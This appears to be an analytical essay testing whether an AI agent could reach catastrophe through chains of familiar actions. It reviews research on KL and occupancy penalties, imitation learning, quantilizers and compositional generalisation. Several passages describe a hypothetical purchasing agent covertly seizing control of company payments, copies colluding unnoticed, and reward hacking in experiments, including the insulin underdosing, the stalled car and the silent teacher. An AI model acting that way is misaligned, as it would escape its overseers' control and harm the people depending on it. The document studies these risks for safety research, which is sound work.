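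A line on one of Madoff's statements looked like a real trade, with a real company and a price its shares had reached. Someone reading the statements line by line could easily have found nothing wrong. The fraud was obvious only to someone who compared the totals with an outside record.

The case is weaker evidence for the rest of premise 1. Filling in ledgers and printing statements are ordinary work, but backdating a trade is dishonest in itself, and a colleague who knew the true date could have objected to that one entry. Each of the purchasing agent's steps would pass such a check. Madoff's victims also recovered almost 94% of their losses through the fund, so even this enormous fraud was far from an irreversible catastrophe. And a scheme that pays old clients with new clients' money collapses when too many clients ask for their money back, whereas an agent with real control of a company's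 payments faces no such limit.

### How finely should we describe a step?

A critic can object that whether the purchasing plan is familiar depends on how finely we describe it. With a fine enough description, everything in the plan is familiar, just as readers already know every word in a new novel, and premise 2 is true but trivial. But everything is new if we describe the plan coarsely enough, because no training run ever contained this company, with these suppliers, in this particular year. Calling the steps "familiar" therefore doesn't support the argument unless there is a principled level of description.

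There are several candidates for that level, and they give different answers about the purchasing plan.

| Unit of description | What it implies about the plan | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A token | The whole plan is familiar, since it uses no new words. | So is a design for an unheard-of weapon. |
| A single message or command | Each action is familiar, and the sequence is new. | The same payment can be routine or decisive, depending on what came before. |
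| A practice task that training scored | Each step amounts to a few familiar tasks, and the sequence is new. | The length of a task depends on the developer and can change. |
| A whole job, such as a year in purchasing | The plan is new. | So is an honest year in the same job. |

The scored practice task is the most promising of these, because it shows how far into the future the consequences counted in training could extend. In the training runs of Yu and colleagues, an email could affect the score for its own task, but its possible effects a month later did not count. When a model practises comparing suppliers, the score can depend on whether its recommendation meets the buyer's requirements, but not on whether the buyer will be unable to drop the supplier next year, unless the task runs that long or its designers thought to estimate this.

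So training shapes behaviour within a task but leaves the longer-term consequences largely unchecked. By this standard, the eight steps are individually familiar but the plan as a whole is unfamiliar, as the argument requires.

The standard has two weaknesses. First, a single model has had feedback at more than one level, because the training algorithm corrects it on every token when it first learns to predict text. Second, developers choose how long a task is. A developer could put a model through a simulated year in a purchasing office and score it at the end, and the whole plan would then fit inside one task. That might make the model safer if the scoring penalised taking control that nobody had given it, but it might also give the model practice at the kind of long-range strategy that worries people.

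Another test of familiarity is whether the model's behaviour carries over from one case to the next, but skill can carry over without conduct. When the coin was moved in CoinRun, the agent kept jumping gaps but ignored the coin. A step can therefore be familiar in terms of skill but not conduct. The argument from familiar steps needs only familiarity of skill, because it only has to show that the agent could write the memo or place the order. The coverage version needs familiarity of conduct, which is harder to establish.

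We can also avoid choosing a level of description by comparing the plan with a year of honest work in the same office. The honest agent also compares suppliers, writes memos and links software systems, and its work lasts just as long, so at almost any level the plan is about as familiar as the honest work. If a critic chooses a level so coarse that the plan counts as too novel for a model to manage, then honest long-term work should be too novel as well, and agents should be unable to do it. The plan differs in where its steps lead, and a critic would need to explain why that makes the steps harder to carry out.

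This comparison answers most of the objection about levels of description, but it leaves out the help an honest agent gets from people, who correct it as it works towards the goal they set. An agent with a hidden goal gets no such help and has to notice its own mistakes. The plan could therefore be harder than the year of honest work, even though none of its steps is less familiar.

### Companies already do this

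A different objection is that the argument proves too much, because companies and people already combine ordinary actions to pursue their own goals, and the result is rarely a catastrophe. Grace makes this point about the general case for AI risk by rewriting it with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals that differ from what is good for people, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones. They can also do things that no individual can, and they seek power. The argument would then conclude that corporations will take control of the future and ruin it. Corporations do cause real problems, but most people do not think they will destroy humanity.

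Grace says that if there are good reasons why corporations are less dangerous than the argument implies, anyone making the argument about AI has to state those reasons and show that they do not apply to AI.

Much of this is compatible with the argument from familiar steps. Its premises are also plausible for a company, where the staff know how to do each job and the managers choose and order the jobs with an aim in mind. They would imply that a company could do terrible harm through routine work, as Madoff's firm did. Because that conclusion is not absurd, the parallel does not refute the claim that catastrophe is possible. It does weaken any argument from the same premises that catastrophe is likely, since millions of firms have had the ability to do ordinary things for selfish ends and very few have done harm on Madoff's scale.

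A related objection is that people "take over" tiny parts of the world all the time by earning money and buying property, and an AI system with unusual goals might do the same. It could become extremely rich through trade, without violence or deceit, and stop there if seizing the rest wasn't worth it. In that case, a long chain of familiar steps towards the system's own goals would lead to a successful business rather than a catastrophe.

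That route is narrower for AI systems than for people. Grace acknowledges that AI systems will probably not be paid wages, so their owners will receive the proceeds of their work. She suggests that an AI system might instead gain influence through how it does its job, for example by writing an advertisement that satisfies the client and also slightly advances its own aims. The purchasing agent gains control in a similar way. Trade is relatively safe because both sides know roughly what they are giving up, whereas the company agreed to eight improvements but not to giving up control of its spending.

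Defenders of the argument also point to three differences between companies and AI systems, which concern scale, speed and copying.

One reply is that ordinary companies are too small to be the right comparison. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, written in answer to Grace, points out that the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company, and that we should expect the biggest dangers to come from the most powerful organisations. The record of governments is also less comforting than that of companies, since governments have used lists, timetables and requisition orders to carry out deportations and mass killings. Companies also stay limited partly because they consist of people, who are hard to coordinate and only partly share the firm's aims. A large enough group of AI systems might not have those limits.

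How much this matters depends on how capable the AI systems would be in total and how much of their work they would direct towards goals of their own, and nobody knows either quantity. Grace notes that systems which together were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. In 2022 she could describe a future in which few systems tried to bring about outcomes in the world. That future looks less likely now that companies have given agents budgets and let them hire staff, but the share of agents' work that serves hidden goals could still be close to zero.

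Speed matters because people usually restrain companies slowly, through audits, lawsuits, elections and newspaper investigations. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, the SEC had received credible and specific allegations about Madoff going back to at least 1999, nine years before the fraud collapsed. An agent that can write a memo or a program in minutes could do a comparable amount of paperwork long before the next annual audit. But it still has to wait for any approvals it needs. The purchasing agent might write its memo in a minute and then wait two weeks for the finance director to read it. So speed adds the most danger where companies have already removed the approvals.

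The clearest difference is that AI models can be copied. The prosecutor in the Madoff case said the scheme could not have been the work of one person, and the U.S. Department of Justice counted nine guilty pleas besides the five convictions at trial. Madoff depended on all these people to go along with him, and any of them could have gone to the police. A company planning something terrible has the same problem, because its employees have their own consciences and careers. But if one copy of an AI model would go along with a harmful plan, other copies in the same position probably would too, and thousands of companies may be using that model at once.

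Even so, copies do not automatically act as a team. Each has its own instructions and its own record of what has happened, and to cooperate secretly they would have to find one another and communicate unnoticed. Copying also makes models easier to check than human employees, because a developer who finds a dangerous tendency in one copy has found it in all of them.

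## Do familiar actions keep a model in familiar situations?

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning often penalise it for departing from the model they started with, hoping to keep it close to behaviour they already know. If this worked, it would support the coverage version of the novelty objection. A model that always acts roughly like a trusted model should meet roughly the situations in which people have seen the trusted model behave well.

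This reasoning is sound for short runs but can fail over long ones, even when the new model's behaviour at each step is almost indistinguishable from the trusted model's.

### Measuring a small change in behaviour

Let β be the base policy, meaning the trusted behaviour, and let π be the newly trained policy. A policy's action distribution in a situation is its list of probabilities for the actions available there. For example, β might answer a supplier's email at once with probability 0.30, and π with probability 0.33. The usual measure of the gap between two such lists is the KL divergence, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler:

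KL(π ‖ β) = sum over actions a of π(a | s) × ln[π(a | s) / β(a | s)]

The divergence is measured in nats because the formula uses the natural logarithm. It is 0 if the two lists are identical and infinite if π sometimes does something that β never does. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, interpret it as the evidence you can expect to gain in favour of π if you watch π act without knowing which of the two policies you are watching. A gain of 1 nat multiplies the odds that you are watching π by about 2.7.

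The same measure works for a whole run. The world responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so the world's terms in the probability of a run cancel when we divide one probability by the other:

P(run under π) / P(run under β) = [π(a₀ | s₀) / β(a₀ | s₀)] × [π(a₁ | s₁) / β(a₁ | s₁)] × …

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Averaging that sum over the runs that π produces gives

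KL of the whole run = expected value of (KL at step 0 + KL at step 1 + KL at step 2 + …)

The divergence of a run is therefore the expected sum of the divergences at its steps, so it can grow large even if the divergence at each step is tiny.

Action distributions leave out how often the agent gets into each situation. The occupancy measure includes this:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × expected value of (X₀ + γX₁ + γ²X₂ + …)

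Here Xₜ is 1 if the agent is in situation s and takes action a at time t, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later steps get less weight, and multiplying by 1 − γ makes the values of μ sum to 1. μ(s, a) is roughly the share of its time the agent spends taking action a in situation s. Two policies can have nearly the same action distribution in every situation and still have very different occupancy measures, because each action affects which situation comes next.

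### A walk with a slight lean

A random walk along a line shows how this happens. The walk starts at 0, and at each step it goes up by one with probability 0.5 and otherwise down by one. A changed policy goes up with probability 0.55. The divergence at each step is

0.55 × ln(0.55 / 0.5) + 0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.5) = 0.0524 − 0.0474 ≈ 0.005 nats

After 1,000 steps, the total is about 5 nats and the changed walk's average position is +100. The original walk ends at +100 or higher only 8 or 9 times in 10,000, while the changed walk does so about half the time.

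| Steps | Total divergence | Average position of the changed walk | Chance that the original walk ends there or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 nats | +10 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 5 nats | +100 | 8 or 9 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 50 nats | +1,000 | less than 1 in 10²³ |

The average position of the changed walk grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the spread of the original walk grows only with its square root. After 1,000 steps, the original walk's standard deviation is about 32, so +100 is 3.2 standard deviations from its average. For small leans, the total divergence is half the square of that number of standard deviations, which again gives 5 nats. A smaller lean can therefore produce the same relative shift over a longer run. Over 100,000 steps, going up with probability 0.505 produces this shift, with a divergence of 0.00005 nats per step.

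Every step in the changed walk is one that the original walk takes all the time, but the small differences in probability all point the same way. If we instead chose the direction of each step's lean at random, keeping its size the same, the divergence over 1,000 steps would still be 5 nats, but the average position would typically be only about 3 places from 0. KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, not whether the changes accumulate in one direction. Training on a reward can give the changes a consistent direction, and so can a goal.

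### Slightly less insulin

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan found in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that the same thing can happen in a more realistic setting, a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy monitors blood glucose and chooses insulin doses. Their base policy imitated a standard controller that the simulator's original designers had tuned. The true objective was a standard measure of the patient's health risk, but the training reward prioritized the cost of insulin.

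In one insulin-dosing example, a policy's action distribution stays close to the base policy's. At a typical step, it is only somewhat more likely to give slightly less insulin. Yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range, because each small shortfall leaves glucose a little higher at the next decision. This is reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the measure used in training but fails at the goal the measure stood for.

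In another of their simulators, cars merge onto a highway. The training reward was the average speed of all the cars, and the true objective was a short commute. The trained policy kept its car stopped on the on-ramp, which let the highway traffic move fast but left the cars behind it waiting forever. Any driver might wait another second on an on-ramp, but almost none would wait there indefinitely.

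In both cases, the policy reached situations that the base policy hardly ever reached. These experiments therefore show that familiar actions can lead a model into unfamiliar situations, but they do not show a harmful plan in which every local situation is familiar too. A monitor that tracked glucose levels would have detected the problem long before the patient was seriously harmed.

### Why a penalty on actions can fail

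Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that the usual kind of penalty, which increases with the average gap between action distributions over the steps of a run, cannot guarantee against this. The result holds for almost any measure of that gap. For every such penalty, there is an environment in which some policy improves its penalised score while doing worse than the base policy on the true objective.

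In the proof's environment, an agent almost always starts in a good state. At each step, the base policy has, say, a 1% chance of moving to a bad state that it can never leave. The new policy has a 2% chance. While the agent is in the good state, the new policy's KL divergence from the base policy is about 0.004 nats per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the share of time in the good state falls from a half to about a third.

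If we make both chances ten times smaller and the time horizon ten times longer, the penalty falls to about 0.0004 nats per step, but the share of time in the good state still falls from a half to a third. So however heavily we weight the penalty, it is too weak to prevent this shift over a long enough horizon. The training reward in this environment favours the bad state but matches the true reward elsewhere, so the two remain correlated overall.

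The theorem shows that such an environment exists, but not how common such environments are. In the traffic simulator, the best-tuned action penalties did nearly as well as the alternatives. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the problem disappears for a chatbot that gives a single answer to a prompt, because its action distribution and its occupancy measure then diverge by the same amount. They expected these amounts to differ once developers trained language models over many turns or with tools, as developers now do.

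### Penalising the situations instead

A penalty on occupancy measures comes with a guarantee. Suppose the training reward and the true reward have a correlation of r over the situations and actions that the base policy visits. Measure each gain in standard deviations under the base policy. Then, according to the main theorem in *Correlated Proxies*,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [training gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

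The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares the two occupancy measures. It is the ratio of how often the new policy visits a situation-action pair to how often the base policy does, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. The theorem applies only if the base policy has some chance of visiting every pair that the new policy visits.

For example, suppose r is 0.8, the training reward has risen by 0.9 standard deviations and χ² is 1. The true reward must then have risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.8, or 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² were 4, the lower bound would be −0.375, so the true reward might have fallen. The proof splits the training reward into a part that follows the true reward and a part that does not. A policy can exploit the second part only by spending more time where that part is high, and the χ² term limits the gain from doing so.

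Nobody can calculate these occupancy measures exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart and used its output as an estimate. For the simulated patients, the table gives the median of five training runs at the best penalty strength they found. The scores measure health and are given in thousands, and a score closer to zero is better.

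| Policy | True score |
|---|---|
| Trained without a penalty | −599.0 |
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Penalty on actions, χ² | −74.8 |
| Penalty on actions, KL | −73.4 |
| Penalty on occupancy, χ² | −47.6 |
| Penalty on occupancy, KL | −48.9 |
| Trained on the true objective | −43.4 |

A well-tuned action penalty prevented the disaster, but it also prevented any improvement over the base policy. With the KL version, the score was −459.9 at one weak setting and between −98.3 and −73.4 at the stronger settings, never better than the base policy. The occupancy penalties achieved most of the possible gain, though they also did worse than the base policy when they were too strong.

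Later work casts doubt on how far this extends. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) compared three policies in each of four small gridworlds: a safe reference policy, a policy that hacks the reward, and a policy trained on the true objective. They tested whether any strength of occupancy penalty would rank the policy trained on the true objective above the other two. The penalty must be weak enough for that policy to beat the reference, but strong enough to rank the hacking policy below it.

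In one gridworld, the agent earns a point per step for each diamond in a goal area and loses a point for each rock, until it flips a switch that makes each rock appear to be worth 10 points. No penalty strength worked in this gridworld in any of ten training runs, under either of two divergences. In two other gridworlds, the share of runs in which at least one strength worked ranged from 0% to 60%. In the fourth, it ranged from 40% to 100%. In both cases, the share depended on the divergence and on how the researchers added randomness to the policies.

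Opryshko and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they ranked finished policies rather than training new ones under the penalty. One of their gridworlds is a version of a tomato-watering task on which Laidlaw and colleagues had reported success. The results probably differ because Laidlaw and colleagues had trained their reference policy on the true objective and then added some random actions, so it was already close to good behaviour. An occupancy penalty works well if the improvements people want are closer to the base policy than the hacks are, but nothing ensures that they will be.

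The answer also depends on what counts as a situation. In a plan like the purchasing agent's, a record of the invoices and access requests the agent handles could look normal. A record of who controls the company's payments would look unusual, but someone would have to think of keeping it.

### An imitator cannot rule out what it has never seen

So far the base policy has been one people could trust. For a language model, the base policy is usually another model trained to predict what people write, so staying close to it is different from staying close to how people behave.

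Suppose a person never takes a certain action, and an imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is an excellent copy, since the person's divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. A new policy that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes the action that the person never takes.

Cohen and colleagues proved that a reinforcement learning agent could exploit this gap. In their setup, an ideal imitator learns from the actions of trusted people, and an agent pursues some goal U, such as maximising its total reward, while staying within a fixed number of nats of the imitator over its whole life. Once an event E happens for the first time, there is a policy that scores close to the best achievable on U, as predicted by the imitator's own model of the world, while diverging from the imitator by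 a limited number of nats. That limit depends mainly on the length of the shortest computer program that specifies U and E, and not on how long the agent acts afterwards or how much human behaviour the imitator has learned from.

The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. The imitator considers every program that could have produced the behaviour it has seen. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ and loses weight whenever it predicts badly.
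2. For each program that imitates people well, there is a slightly longer one that does the same until E happens and then maximises U.
3. Because E has never happened, the two programs have always made the same predictions. No amount of data has favoured either of them, so the longer one still has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the shorter one, where Δ is the number of extra bits.
4. When E happens, at least that fraction of the imitator's belief is on maximising U. An agent that starts doing so pays at most about 0.69 × Δ nats in total.

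If the extra instructions took 100 bits, for instance, the limit would be about 69 nats. That averages 0.00007 nats per step over a million later steps, far less than the lean in the random walk.

The theorem applies only when something unprecedented happens, so a defender of the dependence version can fairly point out that it does not show a model could go wrong in an entirely familiar situation. But the unprecedented event can be trivial. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an action likely to result in an email to the White House, and the first working day of a new year would also count. The event need not be difficult to handle or related to the harm that follows.

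More training data helps very little, because simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving car companies, which have enormous datasets but still constantly meet unprecedented road conditions. A reward-maximising agent could just wait for a simple new event.

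### The teacher who learned to say nothing

The ideal imitator in the theorem is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical construction that no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument on a real language model, Mixtral, by having it write conversations between a teacher and a student. An agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's lines. A separate model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and this score determined the agent's reward. The original Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the base policy.

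The industry typically applies a fixed penalty for each token's divergence. The researchers could not make this work, because the agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a high-reward strategy or never learned anything. Instead, they gave it a fixed divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher agent learned to say nothing. Its silence led to silence from the student, and an empty student reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns. By then the transcript contained several silences, which made further silence likely under the base model, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more rewards, which again used budget essentially only once. With 10 nats, it used nearly all its budget on the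 same strategy but only partly succeeded.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates teachers, as their theory predicts.

When they asked GPT-3.5 to compare transcripts, it preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time. They also tried longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, and so less divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. They advise developers to track total divergence rather than divergence per token.

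The evidence is limited. The model and training were weak by today's standards, there were few training runs, and the researchers discarded one 10-nat agent because it had learned too little. Silence is also a simple strategy, so the experiment could not test the claim that maximising a reward is simple enough for an imitator to give it real weight. The bad behaviour was also only a teacher's rudeness, which is far from catastrophic. The experiment does show that an agent can make an early switch that adds little to its KL divergence from the base model, then spend the rest of the run on behaviour the base model would almost never have started.

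### Choosing from the better half, twenty times

A different way to keep a system near trusted behaviour is to limit how hard it optimises. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarises one such proposal, the quantilizer, by its researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what a human would probably do. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the top fraction q (the top 10% if q = 0.1).

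No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as before. Write D(a) for the trusted probability of an action and c(a) for any harm it does, where harm is never negative. The expected harm is

sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ sum of [D(a) / q] × c(a) = (1/q) × the expected harm under D

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks a. A 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times as harmful as the trusted distribution, whatever the harm is and even if nobody has thought of it. Taylor showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better at the goal.

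The bound applies to each choice the quantilizer makes. If it chooses a whole policy for a run of T steps, it makes one choice, so the expected harm can grow by a factor of at most 1/q. If it chooses each step separately, these factors can multiply, and the bound for the run becomes (1/q)^T. With q = 0.5 and T = 20, choosing a whole policy can at most double the expected harm, but choosing step by step can multiply it by up to 2²⁰, or about a million.

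For example, suppose a harmful sequence has 20 steps and a human clerk would take each step 45% of the time when it comes up. The clerk would complete the sequence about once in 9 million runs. If all 20 steps rank in the better half for the system's goal, a quantilizer that chooses step by step takes each one 90% of the time and completes the sequence in 12% of runs. Every action in the sequence is ordinary, and the quantilizer departs from the clerk by at most 0.69 nats at each step.

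The bound describes the worst case. Harmful steps will often rank in the lower half, but a system with a harmful goal would rank the steps that serve that goal highly. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The later paper *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to decisions over many steps and gives an efficient algorithm for problems with finitely many situations. Choosing a whole policy still requires a trusted distribution over whole policies, which is much harder to obtain than examples of good emails.

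### What closeness over a whole run guarantees

A limit on the divergence of the whole run does restrict where the run can lead. Suppose some outcome has probability q under the base policy and p under the new one, and the whole run diverges by at most K nats. Whether the outcome happens is one fact about the run, and a single fact cannot diverge by more than the whole. It follows that

p ≤ (K + 0.69) / ln(1/q)

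So the largest allowed p shrinks as q does, but only slowly. With K = 5 and an outcome that the base policy produces once in a billion runs, the formula still allows p to be as high as 27%. The new policy could use its whole budget to attempt the outcome in about a quarter of its runs and behave normally in the rest.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents the best result supporting the novelty objection. It describes an imitator that stays close to a human demonstrator over its entire life, in a world that never resets. The imitator keeps a set of the most plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

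They proved that the imitator's requests for help become rare over time. Its total divergence from the demonstrator grows no faster than the two-thirds power of the number of steps, so the limit for a run 1,000 times as long is only about 100 times as high. If the demonstrator would be extremely unlikely to cause some event, the imitator is also unlikely to cause it. In a toy example, the imitator took over restaurant recommendations for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

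Their guarantee applies to any event, including a long sequence of ordinary steps. If the demonstrator would never string those steps together, neither will the imitator, even though it would take any of them in another context. An objector needs this guarantee about whole sequences, which is a much stronger condition than having seen many examples of each kind of step.

In practice, the guarantee is weak except for things the demonstrator would essentially never do. Suppose there are two possible actions and 1,000 steps, the imitator initially gives the correct model of the demonstrator a 10% weight, and the cut-off for plausible models is 0.01. The formula then gives a useful limit only for events rarer than one in 10^34,000. The proof also assumes that one of the imitator's models matches the demonstrator exactly, which the researchers admit is often unrealistic.

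An imitator also does not pursue rewards, so in 2024 Cohen and colleagues proposed using this cautious imitator as the base policy for an agent that does. Any agent within a given budget of the cautious imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrator, as long as the correct model remains among those the imitator consults. An agent with a finite budget could then never do anything the demonstrator would never do. But nobody knows how to build a practical version, and the agent would sometimes have to stop and ask a person what to do.

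These results show that keeping each step close to familiar behavior, however close, does not limit where a long enough sequence can lead, but keeping the whole sequence close does. An objector who relies on familiarity therefore needs the whole sequence to be familiar, across every run it includes. If developers allow 2 nats of divergence per run and an agent's work takes 300 runs with notes passed between them, the total allowed is 600 nats.

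## Can models combine familiar skills in new ways?

The third premise of the argument from familiar steps depends on compositional generalisation, the ability to succeed at new combinations of skills that a model learned separately. Researchers can measure this only if they know which combinations the model has already seen, so most of the evidence comes from puzzles and small models.

In early tests, neural networks often failed to combine skills they had already learned. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of simple commands that a network must translate into sequences of movements. Networks that had learned "jump" on its own and "walk twice" usually failed on "jump twice". These were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's language models. But in *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues found that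 transformers also did badly on tasks such as multiplying long numbers once the tasks combined enough intermediate steps.

Since then, models have grown and trained on far more varied material, and developers have added reinforcement learning. Models have now helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, so some can clearly combine known methods in new ways. The controlled studies are still useful because they show what this ability depends on.

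### Merging parts or finding a strategy

Two studies from the same research group reached almost opposite results. The earlier one, *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), took pairs of mathematical skills and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on each skill separately. It then tested the model on problems that needed both skills.

The model's accuracy on the separate skills often rose above 69%. On problems about rotating polygons, it gained nearly 70 percentage points from a starting score of 13%. On the combined problems, it usually gained about 6 points or nothing, and its best gains were 7.5 and 15 points. Some of these failures are weak evidence about whether it can combine skills, because it never learned one of the separate skills. For example, its score on pattern-matching problems rose only from 6% to 22%.

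In one combination, the model trained separately on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, such as 21,385 and 2,961, and on finding the real roots of polynomials. It then had to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so comparing the real roots of the two polynomials would not reveal it. The problem is hard because the solver has to see that the idea of a common divisor applies to polynomials as well as to numbers. Training on the two skills produced no improvement on this combination.

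A few months later, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside a box (*RL Grokking Recipe*). The model practised six features separately, including gravity, a moving box and a rotating box, with 1,000 problems for each. It then solved 60–70% of problems with combinations it had not seen, such as gravity in a moving box, compared with almost none before training.

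The researchers explain the difference by how the skills fit together. A simulation of gravity in a moving box needs one piece of code that changes the ball's speed and another that moves the walls, and a programmer can put both into one program without changing either much. The polynomial problem needs a new line of reasoning. The scores fit this explanation. The model solved 70–85% of the basic problems with a single feature, so it would solve roughly 50–70% of the combined problems if it only had to get two features right independently. Joining the features seems to have added very little difficulty.

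The same model scored near zero on simulations with qualitatively different behaviour, such as a ball whose starting position makes it repeat the same path forever. So it could combine what it knew but could not find a new approach when that was not enough.

This comparison is suggestive, but the studies differed in more than the type of task. The simulation study used a newer model. The combinations it tested were absent from the reinforcement learning stage, but the model had already read a great deal of code in its first stage of training, and some of that code probably had gravity and moving walls in the same program.

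### How many combinations a model needs to have seen

In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) built tiny models from scratch, with about 45 million parameters, to rule out earlier exposure. The models could perform two operations on five-character strings. One replaces each character according to a fixed code, turning TSKE3 into 4EUOT. The other moves the first character to the end, turning TSKE3 into SKE3T.

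In the first stage of training, a model saw only pairs of the same operation, either two replacements or two shifts. It scored 0% on mixed pairs, which required one of each. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, a standard method that compares several attempts at the same problem, did not help, even when the model practiced on mixed pairs. But when mixed pairs made up 2.5% of the first stage, the model scored 75% before any reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning then raised the score by up to 10 points.

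Ni and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why reinforcement learning could not help at first. Suppose the model initially answers a problem correctly with probability Q. Training rewards correct answers and penalises KL divergence from the original model, with a weight β on the penalty. The best policy under that objective then answers correctly with probability

p = aQ / (1 − Q + aQ), where a = e^(1/β)

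If β is 0.1, a is about 22,000. A model that starts with a success rate of one in 10,000 can then reach about 69%, while one that starts at one in 100 million can reach only about 0.02%. A model that never produces the combination stays at zero, because reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to build on.

Repeated failures in testing do not prove that the success rate is zero, though, and developers can change the reward. On a family of factory-building puzzles, the model in *RL Grokking Recipe* failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle. The researchers first rewarded it for the share of test cases its solution passed, then only for a complete solution. After a long period with almost no complete solutions, it learned to solve the whole family. The same partial credit did not work on a harder family of puzzles.

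The need for an occasional success may also explain a disagreement about whether reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, trained models to predict the result of applying one string transformation to the output of another. They concluded that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine transformations it already knows. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less encouraging result with chains of small algebra problems, where each answer feeds into the next problem. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had already learned to imitate two-part examples. Without those examples, it didn't help, even though the model could solve the parts separately.

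The paper acknowledges the tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues but doesn't resolve it. One plausible explanation is that a model that has never linked two problems will hardly ever get a chain of three right by luck, so it has no successes to learn from. The experiment in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* fits this explanation. A transformer first learned chains of primitive symbol changes, then learned to solve new problems by training on final answers alone. Before that training, it had solved those problems occasionally, though rarely.

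Once a model has practised some combinations of skills, it can often handle longer ones. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, linked ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. For example, the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3 add up to 7. The linked problem defines X as this sum and Y as X − 6, then uses Y in a question about simplifying an algebraic expression. The researchers compared models that had practised the original problems with models that had practised linked pairs by testing both on chains of three.

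| Model size (parameters) | Score on chains of three after practice on single problems | Score after practice on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

Training on pairs of problems helped at every model size. The 30-billion-parameter model did not beat the 14-billion one, possibly because it uses only part of its network for each token. The models trained only on single problems solved 40–70% of the chains, far above the tiny models' 0%. They had started from general language models, whose earlier training included many texts in which one calculation uses the result of another.

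This benefit seems to come from practice at using one result to get the next. Putting two unrelated problems in the same prompt did not produce it, and the 4-billion-parameter model did worse after practising on such prompts than after practising on the original problems.

### Why practising single operations is not enough

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this question. It describes a task as a graph in which each point is an operation, meaning one use of a skill. An arrow joins two points if the later operation needs the earlier one's result. This gives three levels of difficulty. For each level, the table adds a hypothetical office task and gives the study's results for a model that had practised only single operations.

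| Level | Structure | Office equivalent | Benefit for whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One skill, repeated in a chain | Posting invoices to a ledger, one after another | Slight |
| II | Different skills in a chain | Comparing suppliers, writing a memo from the comparison, then placing the order | Little or none |
| III | Separate branches that merge | Checking stock and prices separately, then using both to decide on an order | Little, and accuracy soon fell to near zero as problems grew |

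The actual tasks involved ways of storing data, such as lists and search trees. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A chain might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One copy was trained on single operations and another on chains, for the same number of steps, and both were rewarded only if the final answer was exactly right.

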